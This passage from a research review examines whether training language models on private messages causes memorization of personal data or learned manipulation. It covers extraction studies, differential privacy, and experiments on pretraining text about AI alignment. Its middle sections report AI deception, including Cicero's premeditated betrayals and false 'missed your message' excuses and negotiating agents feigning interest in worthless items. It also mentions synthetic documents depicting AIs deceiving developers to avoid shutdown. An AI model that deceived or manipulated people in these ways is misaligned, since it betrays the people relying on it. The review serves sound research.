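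High overlap also doesn't prove that a model guessed, since it may have memorized nora.velling@gmail.com even if it could have guessed it. The score identifies hits that are poor evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show that the model didn't memorize them.

Subramani and colleagues found a rate about twenty times as high as the Enron figure. Cues cannot explain the difference, because the Enron figure of 0.95 per cent already includes every hit, whatever its overlap. The models are also an unlikely cause, since Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B are about the same size and learned from the same corpus. The choice of addresses probably matters more. The Enron test drew on one archive of emails, while Subramani and colleagues sampled occurrences from across the Pile, so an address that appeared a thousand times had a thousand chances of being selected. A software project's contact address, copied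 into every file of its code, would be likely to enter the sample and easy to memorize. Some of their prompts may also have contained the answer, for example where a web page prints the same address twice.

The high figure therefore describes mostly public text and shouldn't be applied to private messages. The closest available comparison is between the two verbatim rates that Luo and colleagues report, 1.08 per cent for addresses on public web pages and 0.95 per cent for those in Enron's private email. The models and languages differ, so this isn't a fair test, but it gives no sign that models retain addresses from private correspondence at a higher rate.

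### Planting texts in the training data

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted texts in their models' training data a random number of times so that they could tell memory from guesswork. They trained eight main models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, with and without the planted texts. The planted texts included passages from books, biographies of invented people, court records, chats and test questions. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used fewer levels. The texts that appeared zero times show what a model can guess without having read them. Wei and colleagues also removed matching documents from the web text so that the number of copies would be accurate. The planted copies made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

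One measure is whether a model's loss can be used to tell which biographies it was trained on. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows the probability that the loss is lower on a random planted biography than on a random one left out of training. A probability of 0.5 is chance.

| Copies in training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
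| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy of a message leaves almost no trace, and it takes fewer copies to leave one in the larger model. These figures show only when some trace exists. Recovering the text usually takes more repetition, because a model can have a low loss on a message and still be far from reproducing it.

Corpus size matters as much as the number of copies. Models trained on 500 billion tokens retained less from a given number of copies than models trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus. If that held at any scale, 16 copies among 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in Llama 3's corpus of 15 trillion. A confidential email that occurs once in such a corpus would be very hard to recover. But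 this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested, and commercial models are also much larger than 8 billion parameters, which should make recovery easier.

Company archives also contain more repetition than people might expect. If 15 replies quote an email in full, and five people keep the whole thread, the archive holds 80 copies of that email. A developer who deletes identical messages would still leave a copy in each of the 15 replies, because each reply starts with different text.

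Timing also has a strong effect on retention. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, and included the planted texts in only one part of each model's training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore reduce the risk of using an archive by putting it early in pretraining.

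A model also reveals more when the questioner already knows more. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the missing detail with close to 100 per cent accuracy after training on 16 copies of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. In a separate run, the researchers replaced the identical copies of each biography with different paraphrases. The larger model still learned the personal details, and at high numbers of copies it supplied them from a name more accurately than the model trained on identical copies. Paraphrases don't have this effect with every kind of text. Models trained on paraphrased test questions performed at chance on the originals.

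The planted chats are the closest of these texts to private correspondence. They came from a dataset of conversations between crowdworkers playing assigned characters. Wei and colleagues gave one speaker in each chat a random username and added the conversation to the training data, but left out the character's description. In one chat, a user called FloodBassoon371 talks about dancing as a route to fame and mentions hating country music. The omitted description is of an amazing dancer who cringes at country music. A model that linked the username to the description would leak a personal trait that the training data only implied.

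The leakage was weak. The models did about as well as chance at matching a username to one of ten descriptions. At matching a description to one of ten usernames, their best result was 34 per cent, against 10 per cent for chance, and it took 64 copies of each chat. The second test is probably more sensitive because it compares the probability of the same description after ten different names. The first compares ten different descriptions, and a model may give one a higher probability just because its wording is more common. The more strongly the models memorized the chats, the lower the probability they gave to the speakers' descriptions.

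The people in these chats were paid to play roles, and each conversation was short. A real colleague's habits appear across thousands of messages, which might make them easier to learn than a trait mentioned in one chat, but the experiments with the Hubble models did not test this.

### Fine-tuning on messages

Fine-tuning comes late and uses little data, which matches the conditions in which the Hubble models retained the most. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how much repetition it takes for a model to retain private details at this stage. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks and planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, in short passages of text rather than whole emails. After training, they gave each model the words before a value and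 checked whether it produced the value.

Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4 per cent of the values that appeared in 5 copies, 64.4 per cent at 10 copies and 94.7 per cent at 20. Gemma 2 2B reproduced more at 10 copies, 88.1 per cent, while Gemma 3 1B was near zero at 10 and reached 61.7 per cent at 50. Because each level used different values, Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 with the same 50 values throughout. The rate rose from zero at 1 copy to 36 per cent at 5 and 90 per cent at 10, so repetition caused the increase.

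These counts understate how often each value appeared during training, because training went through the data three times. One of the training tasks was to extract personal details from text, which may have made the models more likely to produce such details than a model trained to write sales emails.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to personal details that appear in the input but not in the output a model learns to produce. Most of a customer's details in a customer-service log are of this kind. The researchers used synthetic financial documents and two sets of German hospital records. In one task, a model read a discharge summary containing patients' and doctors' names and wrote a follow-up care plan.

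Fine-tuning made Llama 3.2 1B more likely to produce the names in its training data, but the leakage was modest. In one test, the researchers gave the model the text before a name plus the name's first letter. The original model produced the correct name 25 times and the fine-tuned model 91 times, though both produced only 15 distinct names. For Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. When the researchers counted any name that occurred anywhere in the records, the 1B model had 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 after, so most of those matches must be names the model would have written anyway. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with addresses.

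Szep and colleagues also found that repetition poorly predicted how often a name came out, explaining less than 24 per cent of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only after the researchers made a roughly tenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. This seems to contradict Noor and colleagues' findings, but the settings differ. Noor's team chose the number of copies and trained the models to output the values, while the frequent names in the hospital records were often useless for the task. A model may be less likely to memorize a customer's name that appears a hundred times at the top of tickets than an order number that the agent has to repeat.

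One person's data can also affect what a model reveals about someone else. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia passages, each address once, and fine-tuned models on the result. They prompted the models with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched the output for the addresses. A version of GPT-2 trained on half of the addresses output 57 of them, and one trained on all of them output 283. Adding addresses also exposed more of those that had been in the data from the start, and the number output from the first tenth rose by a factor of up to about 7.5.

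Removing addresses had a similar side effect. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses that a fine-tuned model had produced and fine-tuned the original model again, it produced new ones. They had to repeat this four times before the same prompts produced no new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also led to new ones. Five control models, retrained without deletions, produced fewer new addresses, so random variation between training runs does not explain the result. The first fine-tuned model had already given the new addresses a relatively high probability, but not high enough for them to appear. If an employee persuades a buyer to delete his messages and retrain, the new model may produce a colleague's address instead of his.

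Some addresses emerged only after later training on similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases, and when they removed text with matching names from the later training data, all but 10 disappeared. A privacy test run right after training on an archive could therefore miss addresses that later fine-tuning brings out.

Guesswork may account for part of these results as well. Borkar and colleagues count every generated address that occurs in the training data. A model that has read more addresses will probably write more of them, and some will match a real person's address only because they combine a common name with a common format. A comparison with Enron addresses held out of training would show how many matches are guesses. A guessed address can bring its owner unwanted email just as a memorized one can, but counting it overstates how much the model has retained.

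### De-identification and private training

A developer can protect people by changing the text before training or by changing the training itself. De-identification, which sellers of company archives promise, changes the text. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared it with several alternatives. The researchers generated 5,000 medical records of fictional patients and added 100 more patients, each with an invented drug, such as "Mabsartinib", in the medication list. These extra records appeared between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 20 billion parameters, and measured the probability each model assigned to the invented drug.

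An automatic filter replaced people's names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders. Models trained on the filtered records assigned the names of the invented drugs about the same probability as models trained on the originals did. The filter had left the drug names in place because they are not identifiers.

This is a hard test for de-identification because de-identification is meant to remove names. If the filter has removed the patient's name, a model that outputs "Mabsartinib" reveals much less than one that also outputs the patient's name. But workplace messages contain many details like this, such as the price a customer agreed to or the illness that kept a colleague at home. Someone who knows a little about the people involved could often work out whom a detail is about.

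Differentially private training leaves the text alone and limits how much the model can learn from any single example. Formally, a training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible finished models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, training is almost equally likely to produce the same model with or without the example, so nobody can learn much about the example from the model. To achieve this, at each update developers scale down any example's effect that exceeds a fixed limit (called clipping), then add random noise to the total.

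Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without the noise. They recovered none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts when they used both at ε = 5. Clipping alone delayed leakage in some models, but in Gemma 3 it raised the share of values recovered after 50 copies from 61.7 to 83.3 per cent. The table shows how many copies it took before at least half of the values could be recovered from a model, and how much full private training reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

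| Model | Copies needed, ordinary training | Copies needed, clipping alone | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | more than 50 | more than 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's accuracy after private training was no better than chance. Its developers had used differential privacy throughout pretraining, yet after ordinary fine-tuning it revealed 45.8 per cent of the values that appeared 50 times. Private pretraining protects only the pretraining data, so it does not protect an archive that a company adds later.

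The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so training can be up to 148 times as likely to produce a given model with an example as without it. The guarantee also covers only one example at a time. For a phone number that occurs in 50 examples, the exponent grows to 250, which makes the bound meaningless. The zero therefore applies only to the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried, and a better attack could in principle succeed.

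Private training had similar drawbacks in the other experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, models trained this way leaked little but also learned less from the records. Szep and colleagues found that private training cut one measure of leakage by more than 60 per cent on the discharge summaries, but the results varied a lot between runs, and methods applied after fine-tuning were more consistent.

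Zhao and colleagues had another language model rewrite every record and replace any rare detail with a plausible invented one, so that "Mabsartinib" might become an ordinary drug. This balanced privacy and usefulness better than the other methods, though it offers no formal guarantee and requires a model to process the whole dataset. The same instruction applied to email would probably leave manipulation intact, as scrubbing does.

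### Retaining an address and learning a tactic

A model can reproduce an Enron trader's address without having learned how he put pressure on people, because it only has to give a high probability to one string of characters after one particular passage. To use his tactics, it would have to give a higher probability to many different sentences in situations he never wrote about. Extraction rates from the Enron emails therefore don't measure whether models trained on them became more manipulative.

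A model can also learn a tactic without retaining any of the sentences that taught it. An archive might contain 10,000 follow-up reminders that make the reader feel guilty for not replying, each worded differently. Because each reminder appears only once, by the Hubble results almost none would be recoverable from a model trained on a large corpus. But all of them would teach the model to respond to silence by making the reader feel guilty. The model could later write a new reminder that does this without sharing a sentence with the archive, and tests of memorization would not detect what it had learned.

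The guessed email addresses are an example of this kind of learning. The models that Luo and colleagues tested could complete addresses they had never read because they had learned from many others how people usually form them. The researchers rightly don't count this as memorization, but the models still learned it from their training data. People who write sales emails also follow patterns, though less strictly.

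Like de-identification, differentially private training would do little against manipulation. The method is meant to hide individuals while letting a model learn common patterns, and a tactic that appears in 10,000 emails does not depend on any one of them. Tracing a habit to the emails it came from would require a different tool, such as influence functions. Checking whether the model has the habit at all requires examining the new messages it writes after training.

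## Systems trained on negotiation, sales and service messages

Developers have trained models for games, marketing and customer service on messages between people. These systems show what manipulation appeared after such training, and sometimes which part of the system produced it. They don't show whether private text teaches manipulation at a higher rate than public text, because no developer trained an otherwise identical model on matched public text.

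### How Cicero learned to negotiate

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy by negotiating with people in ordinary English. The players' messages count as private correspondence, though they come from a game that allows lying. The website webDiplomacy supplied 125,261 games after redacting personal details. Of these, 40,408 contained conversation, with a total of 12,901,662 messages. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on internet text, on the messages. Cicero then played 40 online games against 82 people, who were not told they were facing a program, and its average score was more than twice theirs.

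A model that only imitated these messages would also have imitated the lies. To prevent this, the developers paired each message with an "intent", the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The archive recorded what players did but not what they had proposed, so the developers trained a separate model on a "truthful" subset of the games to infer the intent from the conversation. To create the subset, they calculated how likely a player was to receive a complaint on the next turn, such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5 per cent of turns where this was most likely. This model then labelled every message in the archive, and the dialogue model learned to write each message from its label. During a game, a planning program supplied the intent.

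According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero's developers used the truthful subset only for the model that inferred intents. They trained the dialogue model on all the messages except 20,563 held back for validation, so its training data included the lies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, instead describe Cicero itself as trained on the truthful subset.

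The labels changed what the dialogue model could learn from the messages. Suppose England writes "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacks Belgium. If the labelling worked, the message was labelled with the promised support, not the attack. The model would then learn that people write this sentence when they plan to give support, although this writer had no such plan. In a small test, the labels matched the content of the messages 97 per cent of the time.

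The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's best move in response. Cicero's messages were supposed to be honest about that move. The intent also included a move for the recipient, and the planner chose whichever of the recipient's plausible moves helped Cicero most. The planner therefore mainly determined what Cicero tried to persuade people to do, while the dialogue model supplied the wording.

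### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues reported that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues read its Diplomacy transcripts and called it "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the plan with Germany before the promise to England, so a later change of plan cannot explain it.

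They also describe a betrayal in which Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked where Cicero had been, it replied, "I am on the phone with my gf".

In December 2022, Cicero's developers used the Reddit account MetaAI_Official to answer questions about lying. They wrote that Cicero might change its mind about a move it had discussed but did not intentionally lie. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, added that it only "lied" by accident. He told Vice in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it was honest, and that its dialogue model had to get past "the density of human lying in the training data". His account as a developer is that those lies affected the model, but he gave no measurements.

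Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs for some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Cicero's developers denied an intention to mislead. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. It argues that Meta's rule against Cicero contradicting its own messages was loose enough for Cicero to obey it and still betray people.

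Cicero's design supports this reading. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players filled in the intents for later turns. Cicero also recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a promise that was accurate when sent could be out of date a minute later. The promise to England was conditional on an invasion, and a list of planned moves cannot represent a condition. The dialogue model probably wrote what a human ally would have written, with no plan tied to the promise. Neither side has traced the message through the system to check.

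Transcripts can show that Cicero deceived people, but not whether it did so more than human players do. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared Cicero with human players over 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the other places. Players entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation. The researchers used software to extract promises and suggestions from the messages, then compared these with the moves that followed. They counted a commitment as broken when a player didn't make a promised move, and persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

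| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. It tried to persuade at about the same rate per message, roughly 8 per cent, but its attempts to persuade people succeeded half as often as people's own attempts, whereas an expert liar should have done better. The measure of broken commitments is weak, though, because only 51 per cent of those the software flagged were real, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance or, presumably, a conditional promise like the one to England. The study therefore suggests that Cicero was more reliable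 than people about specific moves, but it provides much less evidence about the kind of deception that Park and colleagues described.

But the players, who knew that a program was in the game, marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from people. By their own labels, they also lied more to Cicero, telling it 273 lies (about 5 per cent of their messages to it) and each other 45 (about 2 per cent).

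Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but probably not because of its messages. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. These games involved no people to persuade, so they show only that Cicero did not need conversation to play well. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes a researcher who described Cicero's messages as "things a Diplomacy player has said before".

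### Excuses learned from honest people

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero often stopped messaging a player it was about to attack or annoy. It generated honest messages about its plan, but a filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position. On the next turn it often wrote something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players tended to accept this as an honest mistake and keep cooperating, as long as Cicero didn't do this to them twice.

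He may remember the process as simpler than it was. The supplement describes a filter that discarded the worst three of eight candidate messages, and only when the choice of message mattered, so that filter alone would not have blocked every message. Other filters rejected messages that contradicted the plan or made no sense, and together the filters might have left nothing to send.

The planner chose the unwelcome move, and the filters suppressed the warning. Zijlstra presumes that the excuse came from the training data, where players often give it after a silence. Many of those players were probably telling the truth, since people do miss messages in a game with short turns. Cicero had not missed any, so its excuse was false.

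The claim about a girlfriend on the phone is a similar case. According to the supplement, the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life because players often talk about theirs, and the developers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", to reduce this. A model can therefore learn deceptive sentences from honest messages, so removing every lie from a company's archive would not prevent the problem. For example, a support agent may be telling the truth when she writes "I had the same trouble with mine", but the sentence is false when a model repeats it, because the model has never owned the product.

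The model could also learn habits from the messages that it rarely showed in play. The archive contained many insults and other offensive language. When the developers checked about 1,300 unfiltered messages from Cicero's games, their filters for such language caught three, or 0.2 per cent. Yet they could easily get the model to write offensive text by prompting it with a hostile conversation. The model had learned when players are abusive as well as how, so the rate of offensive messages in friendly games was a poor guide to what it had learned. The same may be true of manipulation, and a test that uses only cooperative prompts could miss most of it.

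### Feigned interest in *Deal or No Deal?*

An older experiment separates imitation from reward more cleanly. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained negotiating agents at Facebook. They collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of paid crowdworkers divided a few books, hats and balls between them. Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole set, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The agents were small networks with no pretraining on other text, so they could not have learned their tactics from the web.

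Lewis and colleagues built four versions. One only imitated the conversations. Another went on to practise against a copy of the imitation model, with reinforcement learning rewarding it for the points it won. The other two added "rollouts" to these models, a form of planning at the moment of writing. With rollouts, the agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sends the message with the highest expected reward,

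*R*(*u*) = average over the simulated conversations of *r*(*o*) × *p*(*o*),

where *u* is the message, *o* is the division of items at the end, *r*(*o*) is the agent's points for it, and *p*(*o*) is the probability the model gives to that division after the simulated conversation.

| Version | Agent's average score against people | Person's average score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
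| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The imitation model wrote fluently but gave in too easily. Only the version with both additions outscored its human partners, but it bargained so stubbornly that over 40 per cent of its negotiations failed.

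The agent also feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to it. In the published example, the two hats are worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball are worth nothing. The agent first asks for the hats and the books, offering the person only the ball. When the person refuses, it asks for just the hats. The person accepts this apparent concession, and the agent gets all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this and conclude that their agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design".

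The example comes from the version trained with reinforcement learning and using rollouts. Lewis and colleagues note that the crowdworkers were generally honest, so the imitation model would give a deceptive message a low probability even when that message could earn a high reward. This suggests that the pursuit of reward caused the deception. But they don't report how often each version feigned interest, so the imitation model may have done it occasionally too. An agent that opened by asking for too much would also produce the same conversation without planning the concession.

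Imitation still supplied the raw material. Rollouts can only choose among messages that the underlying model drafts. Suppose that 2 per cent of an imitation model's drafts use some tactic, and that the tactic always gives the best simulated result. With ten independent drafts, the chance that at least one uses it is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent,

so the agent would use the tactic nine times as often as the model it drafts from. A habit that is rare in the training messages can become common once a system selects for results.

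The same agent picked up another misleading habit from people who, as with Cicero's excuse, had mostly meant what they wrote. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the training conversations, messages that opened this way usually came at the end, and further bargaining rarely followed. Lewis and colleagues suggest the agent had learned that offers phrased this way were likely to be accepted.

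### Marketing email

Companies have since applied the same idea to commercial messages. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to write subject lines for marketing emails, using the results of A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen groups respond to different versions. The emails got 33 per cent more clicks than the human experts' baseline, and *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) cites the work as an example of a fine-tuned model outperforming human writers.

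The main result is about clicks, which do not show whether a subject line was honest. A subject line such as "There's a problem with your order" would get many clicks from people whose orders were fine. The extra clicks could have come from clearer descriptions, false urgency or both, and finding out would require comparing the subject lines with the emails and the offers. Marketing email also resembles advertising more than it resembles most private correspondence, because a company sends the same text to thousands of people.

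More recent trials at the online retailer Wine Access used longer messages. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu compared AI newsletters with those by the company's three salaried writers, who spent about three hours on each. Two of the three trials used a custom model trained on five years of the company's best-performing emails, and the other used Anthropic's Claude with a simple prompt, according to Chicago Booth. In one of the custom-model trials, the human and AI newsletters performed about equally well, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*. The AI newsletters cost far less, and the AI approaches had the highest projected profit in all three trials.

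That includes the trial with Claude, which had not been trained on the company's archive. The trials did not compare the two kinds of model directly, but the result is a reason to doubt that a sales archive adds much to what a general model already knows about selling. If so, the archive may also add little manipulation. Profit again measures only efficacy, since a newsletter could raise it with a flattering but untrue tasting note.

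### Customer support

The best workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, published as a working paper in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. The paper studies a software company whose support agents answer small businesses by chat. The company gave some agents an assistant that reads the conversation and suggests replies, which the agents can use, edit or ignore. The assistant was built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old.

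The assistant learned from the company's past conversations. The supplier used records of which agents were top performers and of each conversation's outcome, including whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. It looked for what the best agents did differently, then trained the model to favour replies that expressed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

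The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Among more than 5,000 agents, access to the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced became barely faster and their quality fell slightly. New agents' messages also came to resemble those of the top performers. If the best agents had relied on a manipulative trick, the tool could have spread that too.

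Customers seem to have been treated no worse. Their messages became more positive, and they asked to speak to a manager less often. The agents' tone hardly changed, as it was already very positive. The customers' reactions do not rule out manipulation, since a customer may be pleasant to an agent who has misled him about a refund. But if the assistant had learned to bully people, one would expect the opposite reactions. The case shows that training on private messages can go along with better interactions, at least where solving the problem benefits both sides.

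Sales and debt collection would be a harder test, because a successful call may leave the other person worse off. Brokers sell call transcripts, but no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on real sales or collections calls and measured its honesty. Researchers have mostly used simulated customers. A company that trained a collections model on calls that ended in payment would select for whatever made people pay, whether a workable repayment plan or a threat.

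### Selecting messages by success

Most of these systems chose which messages to learn from or send by some measure of success, such as points, clicks or solved problems. This makes it hard to attribute any manipulation to the text being private. Work on public text shows how large an effect this selection can have without private messages.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two Meta models that write variations on an advertiser's text. One was trained to imitate a curated set of ads, and the other, AdLlama, was also trained with a reward based on how past ads had performed. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations, AdLlama's ads had a 6.7 per cent higher click-through rate than the other model's. The reward therefore made the ads more effective than imitation alone, but the trial does not show whether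 it also made them more manipulative.

Sudhir (2026) used 32,487 A/B tests of headlines from Upworthy, a website known for headlines that make people curious. Fine-tuning a model to prefer the winning headlines made it use clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as often. Many of these phrases hold back a fact to make the reader click, which is at least close to manipulation. All the headlines were public, so the increase had nothing to do with the privacy of the text.

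Some of those winners may also have won by luck. In one of Sudhir's examples, a headline about executing innocent people got 26 clicks from 2,974 readers, and a headline about the cost of executions got 19 from 3,017. The first headline's click rate was 38 per cent higher, but chance could easily produce that difference. A model trained on many such tests learns only the patterns that win repeatedly, and clickbait was evidently one of them.

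Private archives make it easy to select training messages by outcome, because they often record what happened next. A sales team's emails can be matched to a database of closed deals, and a support chat to a note of whether the customer came back. If manipulative emails close more deals, a model trained only on the emails that led to a deal could learn more manipulation than one trained on the team's public web pages, even if the full set of emails contained no more of it than the pages did.

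## Experiments that change what a model reads

An experimenter can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the reward by training several models in the same way and changing only the text. A search of research preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that compares private correspondence with matched public text in this way and then measures manipulation. The search was brief and may have missed one.

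The closest match is *The Secret Agenda* (2025), which describes a game where a model with a secret role tries to get itself elected. More than 30 models lied about their role at least once. An appendix conjectures that the Enron emails in the Pile gave models a "direct pathway" to learning deception. But the researchers did not train any models, and they acknowledge that most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so it isn't known which of these models were trained on the emails. The researchers also prompted the models to play "ruthlessly to win", which could explain the lies even if the emails had no effect.

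### Adding text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text about AI in models' training data, an experiment that has no equivalent yet for correspondence. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a last stage called "midtraining". One model was trained on the ordinary text. Another was trained on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high ("aligned"), and the other's described them behaving badly ("misaligned"), for example by deceiving their developers to avoid being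 shut down.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models had written, on average, about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

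The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the rows marked "late", the researchers added the synthetic documents only after midtraining and used about a tenth as many synthetic-document tokens.

| Training text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
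| Ordinary, AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents late | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned documents late | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Spreading aligned documents through training reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and helped about as much on the textbook questions. Spreading misaligned documents the same way had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions.

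Every model then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This weakened the effect of the aligned documents but did not remove it. Afterwards, the model that had read misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the late documents left the model about 11 points worse than the ordinary one.

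The experiment has several weaknesses. The models answered only by picking a letter, they were far less capable than the best models of the time, and the researchers could afford just one training run for each version. The ordinary model was also a weak baseline. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that had not been trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time after its own post-training. A developer with a good post-training recipe might therefore gain much less from the aligned documents.

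The researchers also gave the models a personality questionnaire, which comes closer to manipulation between people because it covers Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others for gain. Before post-training, the model trained on aligned documents scored lower on this trait than the ordinary model. Post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models.

### Why letters between people may transfer differently

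If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", documents about AI assistants are direct evidence of what text should follow. A salesman's email shows only how salesmen write, so it may have little effect on how a model acts as an assistant.

Tice and colleagues have some evidence that this distinction matters. Adding about 5,200 stories with a kind AI companion, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than adding the synthetic documents. They also trained a model on stories about a virtuous character whose name was a reserved symbol. That model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model when the prompt identified it as that character, so what it learned seems to have been partly attached to the character. The stories also differed from the synthetic documents in resembling the test questions less and spending many of their words on plot and scenery.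 Real correspondence has both features too.

Some private text is more directly connected to the assistant's role. In a saved chat with an AI, one of the writers is an assistant, so flattery in its replies is evidence of how assistants behave. Fine-tuning on customer service logs puts the model in the human agent's place, so if the agent misled customers about refunds, the model would learn to do the same in the role it will have with real customers. Both claims are inferences from how training works, not results of controlled experiments.

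### Flawed answers and emergent misalignment

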